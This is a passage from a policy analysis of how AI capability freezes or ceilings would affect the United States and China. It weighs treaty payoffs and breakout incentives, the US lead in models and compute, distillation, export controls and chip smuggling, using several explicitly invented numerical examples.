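Survival is worth 1 to each country, and full strategic control is worth another 4. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has 70 percent of control, for a value of 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.8, and the follower has 30 percent, for a value of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2. With equal control, each has 3. The payoff is this value multiplied by the probability of avoiding catastrophe, minus costs. A race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe and costs 0.8. A limit has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and costs 0.2.

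| Outcome | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.6 × 3.8 − 0.8 = 1.48 | 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.8 = 0.52 |
| Freeze | 0.9 × 3.8 − 0.2 = 3.22 | 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.2 = 1.78 |
| Ceiling | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.50 | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.50 |
| Race that adds no risk | 0.9 × 3.8 − 0.8 = 2.62 | 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.18 |

Compared with the dangerous race, a freeze gains the leader 1.74 and the follower 1.26, while a ceiling gains the leader 1.02 and the follower 1.98. Both countries prefer either limit to the race, but switching from a freeze to a ceiling moves 0.72 from the leader to the follower. They could easily agree to have a limit but fail to agree on which one.

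The last row is for a government that doesn't believe racing adds any danger, so every probability of catastrophe is 10 percent. A freeze then gains each country 0.6, the development cost it saves. Under a ceiling, the leader loses 0.12 while the follower still gains 1.32. The leader would break even if racing raised the risk from 10 percent to a little over 13. This threshold is low only because the leader counts the cancelled development as a saving. Without that saving, the risk from racing would have to be about 29 percent before the leader accepted a ceiling.

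The illustration probably overstates the follower's gain, because the follower would have to keep paying for development until it reached the ceiling. If the follower saved nothing while the leader still saved 0.6, the follower's gain would fall from 1.98 to 1.38, which is still more than the leader's.

Gan also assumes that each country prefers a successful breakout to mutual restraint, mutual restraint to a race, and a race to waiting while the rival advances. With shares of 0.7 and 0.3, this ranking narrowly fails for the leader, who gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 from a breakout and 3.22 from a freeze. A leader that keeps most of the control under a freeze therefore has almost nothing to gain by cheating.

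The order also fails for the follower, with larger consequences. Racing gives the follower 0.52 and waiting gives it 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6, so without a deal it might drop out and leave the leader to advance alone. The leader would then get 3.2. Compared with that, it gains only 0.02 from a freeze and loses 0.7 under a ceiling, so its interest in a treaty depends heavily on whether it expects the follower to race. If the leader's share is 0.65, the assumed order holds for both countries and the gains over a race barely change. The leader gains 1.68 and the follower 1.32 from a freeze, compared with 1.14 and 1.86 from a ceiling. But the follower still prefers racing to waiting by just 0.04.

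Unequal shares also make a freeze harder to enforce, because the follower gains less by complying but as much as before from a successful breakout. When Gan raises the leader's share from 0.5 to 0.55, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8, and at 0.6 it moves to month 2.9. By the same formula, a share of 0.65 would require a window of about 13.5 months, longer than the 12 available on the first day. If the leader insisted on keeping its whole advantage, the follower might break the treaty as soon as it could.

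A ceiling reduces that temptation but also takes away the leader's warning time. Once the two countries are level, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater in front. Gan finds that an agreement between equals can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. If a cheater has to gain twelve months of full-speed progress for its lead to be decisive, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months is enough, inspections at the baseline price cannot support any agreement.

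The payoffs of 1 and 4 are choices, and Gan states that no evidence guides them. The probabilities of catastrophe are much milder than those in Gan's own simulation, where a race leads to catastrophe 80 percent of the time and a 36-month mutual pause 2.3 percent of the time. With the simulated figures, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after discovering a breakout, so the follower has no reason to fear discovery. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then works only until month 10.4. A treaty that relies on the threat to resume racing therefore works only if a race is dangerous enough to avoid but not so dangerous that nobody would start one.

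### Whether a temporary lead matters

Gan's calibration gives some reason to doubt the assumption so far that a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If the follower breaks out on the first day of a 36-month freeze and the leader does nothing until the freeze ends, the follower overtakes after 12 months. The leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front and its own research is slow. The breakout therefore succeeds only if the follower can use its two years in front to do something that the leader cannot later undo. This result depends on the same assumption of a weak follower as the 81 percent figure, so it would be less reassuring against a country with strong research of its own.

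Anthropic argues in its scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules and norms that govern it. A leader–follower model from RAND gives a possible economic reason to value a lead. Better technology makes wider deployment easier, and developers learn from deployment how to improve the technology. If that feedback is strong, the leader would lose more than its few months' lead under a ceiling, because the ceiling would also interrupt the process that might have widened that lead.

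Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is and how long it lasts. He also asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy and logistics also affect the outcome. These are reasonable questions, and arguing that the leader would shape the rules doesn't answer them. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes that a window of about two years will decide the contest, noting that Amodei earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that the date has since moved to 2028. That delay is weaker evidence against a two-year window now that AI has begun to speed up its own development. But even if transformative AI arrives on time, whoever has it first may not stay ahead.

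The value of a lead probably also depends on how capable the models are. A six-month lead in writing software is useful to companies but can disappear with the next Chinese release, while a six-month lead near the top of Gan's scale could be the difference between AI that helps scientists and AI that surpasses them in every field. A ceiling well below that point would deprive the United States of a modest lead today and perhaps a much larger one later. It would also spare China the risk of falling that much further behind.

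## What the United States would lose at the frontier

The argument that a ceiling would cost the United States more than China has four premises: American companies lead, much of the value of future AI lies above the ceiling, the leader would collect most of that value, and rivals soon copy whatever lies below the ceiling and sell it cheaply, so American companies couldn't sustain themselves on their existing products. The evidence for the American lead is good. But the claim about copying partly undermines the claim about who would collect the value, because rivals who copy quickly below a ceiling would presumably copy quickly above it too.

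### How long the lead is

According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures it with an index that combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models.

Such an index can yield a lag in two ways. The first is to find when an American model reached the same score as a Chinese one. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6, which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached at the end of March, eight months earlier. The second is to divide the gap in points by the frontier's rate of progress. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November, scored 154, or 9.4 points more than DeepSeek's model. Epoch AI's fitted trend shows the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 9.4 points also take eight months.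 The agreement is partly luck. Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek's score runs from 141.0 to 147.2, which is equivalent to about five months of progress, so the difference between a lag of six months and one of eight deserves little weight.

The estimated lag also depends on the method. Epoch AI also reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models have lately been Chinese, so this would put China closer than the older average does. But Epoch gives the average gap over the same period as 8 points, or almost seven months at 14 points a year. The two estimates may differ because the frontier moved faster in 2026. Another possible reason, which scaling01 describes, is that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so the lag changes depending on whether an analyst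 compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it or the next one below.

The U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI fits a single score to results from five fields, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek V4 also did better in DeepSeek's own published results than in CAISI's tests. On a software-engineering test that CAISI had kept private, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

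Most estimates from the second half of 2026 put China six to nine months behind the United States. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July and called it comparable to the best American models. British and American government testers examined its hacking skills in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) and found it closer to six months behind, as Chris McGuire recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. McGuire himself puts China six to eight months behind. In October, former national security adviser Jake Sullivan also estimated a gap of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In a reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), the commenter StanislavKrym got the same result from Epoch's index,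 where Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162, a level an American model had first passed on 23 April. Dan Wang's estimate of six to nine months is at the upper end. DeepSeek's own researchers thought they were three to six months behind, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

The gap between American and Chinese models looks smaller when measured in percentages. Stanford's AI Index put the difference between the top models' scores at 2.7 percent, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was about 3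 percent. Such gaps shrink when tests become too easy for both models. If one model gets 97 percent of answers right and another gets 94, their scores differ by only about 3 percent, but the weaker model fails twice as often. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but Epoch's scores for December 2025 show that they didn't.

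Epoch and CAISI compare released models, but a ceiling would also apply to unreleased ones. If American companies work with a new model for three months before releasing it and Chinese companies do so for one month, a seven-month lag between public models means a nine-month lag between the best internal ones. Withholding a model also slows copying, because rivals can't train on its answers. But Chinese companies may withhold models for just as long, in which case the internal lag would be the same as the public one.

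### What a stronger model is worth

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives an example of the value a more capable model can have. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A ceiling just below that model would have prevented this gain. But stronger models also help attackers find flaws, so a ceiling that bound both countries would weaken attackers as well as defenders, and the net loss would be smaller than the defenders' loss alone.

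Anthropic's larger claim is that a lead compounds. More compute allows more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help build their successors. Stronger models also speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, and a country with a clear lead attracts allies and talent. Anthropic thinks that tighter export controls and less copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030. At a hearing that AEI reported on, Dmitri Alperovitch, founder of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, said that the side with the best models and infrastructure would probably win the century as well as the AI race. If he is right, the United States would give up far more under a ceiling than a few months of better products.

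The evidence supports only a weak version of this claim. The capability gap seems to have widened while the lag in months stayed the same. In Epoch's trend, reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained 14 points a year, while other models gained 6. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

But a lead of 12 to 24 months would require the lag to grow, and so far it hasn't. Chinese models were about six months behind in October 2026, slightly less than the average since 2023, even though American companies were by then using AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic attributes this to smuggled chips, data centres abroad and copying, and it may well be right. But the DeepSeek researchers expected to be only nine months behind if they completely lost the ability to copy American models. That is less than 12 months, and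 it would be a one-time increase, whereas a compounding lead would keep growing.

Much of AI's value may lie below the frontier. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes China's strategy as a bet that models made for particular industries will pay off sooner than frontier models. The American bet on general intelligence depends on high-end chips, huge data centres and continued scaling. The productivity gains of 14 to 50 percent listed in Caixin Global's digest of the AI Index came from models that most of the proposed limits would let people keep. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, and that there is no point at which one side will have conclusively won the contest. It still considers model capability the most important front, partly because better models win customers.

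How much progress a ceiling would prevent depends mainly on its height and duration. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, two years of progress amount to 28 points, more than the roughly 24 between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5. A two-year ceiling at today's level would therefore prevent a lot of progress, even if companies have barely begun to use existing models. A ceiling that ruled out only superintelligence would presumably allow most of that progress.

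Anthropic expects that a country with a better model for finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms could field it within weeks. A shared ceiling would deny that advantage to whichever country would have built such a model first, so what the United States would lose militarily depends on how confident Washington is of staying ahead.

### How long a lead earns a premium

Even if most of the value lies above the ceiling, American companies may not be able to collect it, because they can charge extra for a better model only until a rival sells one that is as good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in $1 billion a month more than a model that rivals can match. The company makes a profit of $2 billion if rivals take seven months to catch up, but loses $1 billion if they take four. The break-even lead is the development cost divided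 by the monthly premium, in this case five months. A ceiling that stopped a model with a shorter lead would save the company money, though its customers would still miss out on the better model.

Rivals shorten the lag partly through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI, The News International reported. McGuire says distillation lets a company skip a significant part of the training process at almost no cost, and he worries that American companies won't be able to justify spending billions on models that others copy for free. But the copier still needs compute for the rest of the training process and for serving customers.

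Even a free copy of a model may not be cheap to use, because running costs rise as models get bigger. Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free, but it runs only on advanced data-centre chips, almost all of which American companies make. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens on its own cloud service, which McGuire notes is more than some versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American competitors, according to Doolpa's account of the CAISI evaluation. The premise that rivals sell copies cheaply is therefore true of some Chinese models, but no longer of the strongest ones.

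Chinese models have also had mixed success with customers. CSIS says a growing number of American companies rely on them, including Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. In June, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes software largely on its own, so American companies may already have lost their premium for some uses. In July, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported a British government finding that the gap between open and closed models in cyber skills had shrunk that year. But Anthropic, which competes with these models, says that businesses adopt them less than closed frontier models and that investors doubt the models can make money. Wang writes in Freedom Frequency that American labs can earn far more revenue. Thompson (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, also expects the frontier labs to be fine.

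The number of followers matters as well as their speed. A single Chinese company that caught up could keep its prices near the American level and share the premium. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese developers, each strong enough to change the economics of AI. With that many sellers, competition would probably push prices down towards the cost of running the models soon after the first few caught up.

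Without a ceiling, an American company that loses the premium on one model can earn a new one with the next. Under a ceiling, it cannot build a model above the limit, so it loses the premium for good once followers reach that limit. A freeze would be much better for American labs, because they could keep charging extra for the models they already have. An American lab that cared only about profit would therefore prefer a freeze to a ceiling at the same level, even though both would stop its research.

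Washington and the labs have recently made copying harder. On 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule began requiring licences for Chinese companies that use large clusters of advanced American chips in other countries, with a threshold of roughly 750 Nvidia H100s. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that better safeguards against distillation have helped to delay Z.AI's flagship GLM-5.5. The chip rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas compute.

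These measures may not work. Nine days before the Business Times article, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) warned that the spread of distillation could undercut the chip controls. In November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it says matches models about three times its size. But if the measures work, they increase the American loss under a ceiling, just as better security against theft would. At the invented rate of $1 billion a month, lengthening the lag from six months to nine would raise the premium on each new model from $6 billion to $9 billion.

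### Sharing out the forgone value

A second invented example shows how copying changes the balance between the countries. Suppose a ceiling would prevent progress worth 80 units and that, with China eight months behind, 60 of those units would have gone to the United States and 20 to China. Of the 60 American units, 40 are the premium that American AI companies earn, at 5 units for each month of lead, and 20 go to Americans who use the models. Each month that copying takes off the lag moves 5 units from the companies to everybody else. Half goes to American users through lower prices, a quarter to China and a quarter to other countries.

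| Chinese lag | American AI companies | American users | United States in total | China | Other countries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 months | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 4 months | 20 | 30 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 30 | 10 |

At eight months, the United States would lose three times as much as China under the ceiling. At four months it would lose twice as much, and with instant copying a third more. Instant copying therefore removes most of the imbalance, though the United States would still lose something because Americans use AI as well as sell it. The remaining imbalance depends on how the savings are divided. If the United States and China each got 15 of the 40 units that instant copying takes from the companies, both countries would lose 35.

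The example also assumes the total stays at 80. If faster copying discouraged research, as McGuire fears, there would be less progress above the ceiling for anybody to give up.

The argument that America loses more is therefore strongest when copying is slow. Its supporters can't consistently claim both that Chinese companies would quickly match everything below the ceiling and that American companies would have kept most of the value above it, unless copying gets harder as models improve, for example because companies stop releasing their best ones. In that case, the copying of today's models would be a poor guide to the future, and the true split would be closer to 60 and 20.

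### Who in the United States would pay

American investors have bet heavily on further progress. The research institute Brookings put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion, and those plans have grown since. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion over three years. By late October, the four American companies and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, including some items unrelated to AI, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported. Some of the leases run for 30 years. A treaty would not release the companies from those contracts, although they could still use the buildings to run existing models.

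The wider economy is also exposed to a ceiling. CSIS calculates that without spending on data centres, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi were together worth $1.22 trillion, about 27 percent of Nvidia's value. A 10 percent fall in Nvidia's shares alone would therefore have erased about $450 billion, more than a third of the combined value of the four Chinese companies. The national loss would be smaller, because part of the expected profits would have come from other Americans, but voters with retirement savings would still notice.

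Investors have already seen how cheap copies could hurt these valuations. DeepSeek wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks in early 2025, Gul recalls, but the spending continued. AI shares fell sharply again in the autumn of 2026, and on 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 percent. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. A ceiling would add to all these worries. But shareholders who have already written off part of the expected profits have less to lose from a ceiling than they did in the summer.

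Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on selling frontier models, would probably lose the most in proportion to their size. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are better protected. They have more than half of the world market for cloud infrastructure, according to CSIS, and could rent out computers to run whatever models customers wanted, including Chinese ones.

Businesses that only use AI might gain at first, because prices would fall as more developers reached the ceiling, but they would lose later. A company that already prefers a cheap model some months behind the frontier, as Airbnb apparently does for customer service, would lose nothing until it would otherwise have adopted a model above the ceiling. If the ceiling lasted for many years, these businesses and their customers could bear most of the American loss, because competition would eventually have eroded much of the labs'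 premium even without the ceiling.

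## How far American computing power keeps its value under a ceiling

Under a ceiling, American companies could no longer charge more for having better models, but they would keep their computers. Avi Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in October 2026 that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and that this lead is worth years, while its lead in models is worth a few months. If both countries had to stop at the same level of capability, the United States could still run about nine times as much AI.

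Parrack was writing about pacing, by which he means running frontier research below its maximum speed while continuing to deploy AI. He assumes that pacing is good for safety and asks whether it is compatible with American national security. A fixed ceiling is stricter than pacing, so only some of his argument applies to it.

### Checking the Forethought figures

Part of the case for pacing has little to do with compute. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had delayed OpenAI by weeks to months by the autumn of 2026, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace might avoid enough setbacks that it wouldn't slow progress overall. Pacing would also give American labs time to protect their models. He calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if China can copy or steal them.

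More compute allows faster research and wider deployment. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research roughly 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast. Returns diminish because some experiments can't start until others finish. The American lab could also match its rival's speed with 29 percent of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security or customers.

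The compute gap between the leading American and Chinese labs is much narrower than the gap between the two countries. Both figures can be right only if the American lab has a smaller share of its country's compute than the Chinese lab has of China's. If the Chinese lab held a quarter of China's compute, for example, the American lab would hold about a tenth of America's.

For deployment, Parrack arrives at a ratio of 17 to 1. Count China's compute as 1 and America's as 9. If China spent half of its compute on research, it would have 0.5 left. The United States could match that research with 0.5 and have 8.5 left, which is 17 times as much. This is correct if the United States matches the Chinese effort once. But Parrack says that each American frontier lab could match it "for a small fraction of its own compute", and if *n* labs did so, the ratio would be

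(9 − 0.5*n*)/0.5 = 18 − *n*.

Four labs would bring the ratio down to 14. A lab with a tenth of American compute would also have to use more than half of its 0.9 units. Both problems disappear if the Chinese labs work separately. Four American labs could then each match one of four equal Chinese labs, using 0.5 units in total, and the ratio would again be 17.

### From a slower pace to a fixed limit

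The deployment part of the argument holds up best under a ceiling. American labs at the limit couldn't lawfully raise capability, so all 9 units could go to running AI. While China spent half its compute on catching up, the ratio would be 18 to 1. Once China reached the limit, it could also use its research compute to run AI, and the ratio would fall to 9 to 1. Parrack's 17 to 1 therefore applies, at best, only while China is catching up, which might take about a year if the ceiling were at the present American level.

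Faster research would be worth much less, because American labs couldn't use it to pass the limit. It would matter again if the agreement ended or if the United States had to restart after a Chinese breakout. Parrack's hope that pacing might not slow progress doesn't apply to a ceiling, which stops everyone at the same level however carefully they approach it. Security would also matter less, because thieves could steal little that China wasn't free to build, except for any stronger models that a low ceiling had let American companies keep.

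A country with more compute also gives up more work under a ceiling. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and a stronger model would do 50 percent more useful work on the same chips. A ceiling would then deprive the United States of 4.5 units of work and China of 0.5. The American lead would be 8 units of work with the ceiling and 12 without it, although the ratio would be 9 to 1 in both cases. Parrack's argument therefore gives good reason to think that the United States would keep a strong position under a ceiling. It doesn't show that the United States would give up little, and it suggests that the loss would be large in absolute terms.

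### What the compute ratios count

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power range from about five to one to ten to one, partly because they measure different things. In Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the ratio for total "compute capacity" at roughly seven to one, but he gives no method. The website *US vs China* gives seven or eight to one, based on Epoch AI's data on large computer clusters from March 2025, which list the equivalent of 850,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States and 110,000 in China. Those data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance, so the ratio is right only if the missing clusters are split between the two countries in the same proportion. That is doubtful, because Chinese owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason to hide them.

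Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at ten to one in November 2025, based on the total operations each country's chips can perform. Parrack's nine to one is also a national total. RAND made an earlier version of Parrack's argument in May 2025, giving the United States 77 percent of total compute and China 12 percent, a little over six to one. It noted that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. They can use the rest to serve more customers, try more approaches and sell AI services abroad, all of which would remain legal under most ceilings.

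The lowest figure comes from the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI in 2024 and China about 15 percent. It projected that those shares would stay about the same through 2027.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. It puts the ratio at six or seven to one in 2027 unless Washington tightens its controls. This is probably the most useful way to count Chinese compute when assessing a ceiling, because a Chinese company can run a permitted model on a rented chip in Malaysia as easily as on one in Shanghai. The American count is less satisfactory because it leaves out the compute that American companies own abroad.

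The United States stays ahead whichever ratio is used, but the size of its lead changes. At five to one, Parrack's calculation gives the United States 9 times as much compute left for deployment as China, instead of 17 times.

### Moving compute from research to customers

A plan from the AI Futures Project would turn research compute into deployment directly. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that AI companies log every job on their chips, classify it by whether it helps to improve capabilities, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. The companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research. In the example that Larsen and Dean give, a lab's compute moves as follows:

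| Use | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The lab could serve customers with 2.7 times as much compute without buying more chips. The gain for the whole country would be smaller, because many American chips are outside the frontier labs and already in use for other work. But the change would reduce the loss for the labs, which could sell more use of their existing models while they waited to build better ones. This would require customers to want more at a price that covered the running costs.

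The effect on the race depends on whether China does the same. Suppose the American lab has 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and both start with 64 percent of their compute in capabilities research. If only the American lab drops to 19 percent, it has 3.5 × 19 = 66.5 units of research compute against 64, so it has lost almost its whole advantage. Larsen and Dean suggest a cap of 15 percent, which would leave it with 52.5 units and, with square-root returns, make its research about 9 percent slower than its rival's. If both labs accepted the cap, the American lab's research would still be 1.9 times as fast. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) also insists on reciprocal Chinese restraint. But a slowdown by the United States alone would do less damage than these figures suggest, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy.

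Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think this delay is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to prepare something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's treaty. They admit that capabilities research is hard to define. For example, they would count customer conversations that a lab later trains on, because those also improve its models. A fixed ceiling would need some of the same bookkeeping, because a company that claimed to be serving customers could instead be training a stronger model.

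### If China pools its compute

American compute belongs to competing companies, and Parrack considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. With a nine-to-one American lead in compute, an American lab needs 11 percent of the national total to match all of China's. The lab with about a tenth would fall just short, so its 1.9-to-1 research advantage over a single Chinese lab would become a small disadvantage against a national Chinese project.

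To pool its computing power, China would have to take chips away from its own firms and public services. Under a ceiling, a national project could reach the limit sooner but couldn't lawfully go past it, although it would be dangerous as the basis for a secret breakout. Pooling would also do little for deployment, since state control of a chip doesn't help a hospital or factory get more work out of it. The objection is therefore more serious for a pace limit that binds only the United States than for a ceiling that both countries keep.

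### Whether export controls hold

The American lead in compute rests partly on export controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that these controls restrict semiconductors as a means of targeting AI. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips, and some experts expect frontier training to need millions by 2030. A ceiling would rule out much of that training. The controls would then mainly restrict how much permitted AI China could run. That would make them harder to defend as a safety measure, and might make them something the United States could trade in a negotiation.

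The Commerce Department's November rule on Chinese use of American chips abroad closed one large gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies.

The market reacted within days. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centres were trying to rent Nvidia's B300 chips to American customers. If a fifth of the compute available to China went to American users, the American side would gain what China lost, and the ratio of 9 to 1 would become 9.2 to 0.8, or 11.5 to 1.

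Smuggling, however, reduces the American lead in computing power. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, enough to fill one or two of the largest American data centres. Part of the evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports exporting there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia counts as trade between the two only in China's figures. Some of these servers are ordinary, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia are worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which points to AI chips. The paper also notes that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

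Even leaky controls make compute more expensive. A week after the rule took effect, Ferreira (2026) reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* prices of up to $3.4 million per server, five to six times the American price. The average penalty is surely lower, since most Chinese companies also use cheaper chips. The AI Futures Project had earlier put it at around 60 percent.

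Washington could give away much of this computing advantage by licensing better chips for export to China. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that a training cluster of Nvidia's B30A chips would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s. If Nvidia could sell the B30A to China, Chinese labs could have computers as powerful as American ones.

### Chinese chips and power

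China's chip industry is still far behind America's. The best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which projects that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. The gap in output is even larger. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites IFP estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, which makes American output 43 to 111 times as high. This ratio covers only one year's production and only Huawei on the Chinese side. China also uses older chips, imports and smuggled goods, so the figure doesn't measure the ratio of compute the two countries can use.

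China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, gets fewer working chips from its process than its Taiwanese competitor TSMC, and the chips perform worse. To catch up fully, SMIC would need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The AI Futures Project expected SMIC to still be behind in 2027 and 2028, when the project thought AI would begin to improve itself very quickly. This lag is reassuring for the United States in a short race, but a ceiling that lasted ten years would give SMIC much more time to catch up. None of the proposed limits on models would stop China from improving its factories.

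Rhodium Group's scenarios show how much could change by 2030. These are its ratios of American compute to the compute available to Chinese firms:

| American policy | Weak Chinese chip output | Strong Chinese chip output |
|---|---:|---:|
| Looser, with access through American cloud companies | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group thinks a muddled path between the two policies is most likely. The United States stays ahead in all four cases, but at a ratio of three to one it would have lost two thirds of the advantage that Parrack counts on. Strict enforcement matters far more if Chinese production falls short of expectations. A ceiling could also slow the construction of American data centres, because many investors are funding them in the expectation of stronger models. If those investors cut spending while Beijing kept subsidising chips for self-reliance,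 the ratio could fall faster than in Rhodium's scenarios.

Electricity is another weak point for the United States. According to the website *US vs China*, power supply limits American capacity to add compute in ways that it doesn't limit China's. Plentiful electricity lets China make more use of inefficient chips, though it can't replace missing ones. If a fifth of American chips were idle because they were waiting for a grid connection, a lead of 9 to 1 would in practice be about 7 to 1.

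### When capped AI becomes cheap

Compute is valuable because it is scarce, and a ceiling might end that scarcity. An older report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability was falling about a thousandfold in five years, which means each year's cost was roughly a quarter of the previous year's. Developers spend these savings on stronger models when there is no ceiling, but under one they could only do the same work for less money or do more of it.

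Suppose, with invented figures, that each country has 20 units of useful work for capped AI. At first the United States has enough compute for 9 units and China for 1. If the cost of running the models also falls to a quarter each year, the American advantage disappears in a little over two years, even though the United States still has nine times as many chips:

| Years under the ceiling | American work | Chinese work | Ratio |
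|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 5 to 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.25 to 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 1 |

The timing is very uncertain. The CNAS trend covers training costs, and running costs may fall more slowly. Part of the saving comes from better hardware, which the export controls try to keep from China. A ceiling like MIRI's, which also bans research on better algorithms, would keep compute scarce for longer and so preserve more of the American advantage. People would probably also find new uses for AI as it got cheaper.

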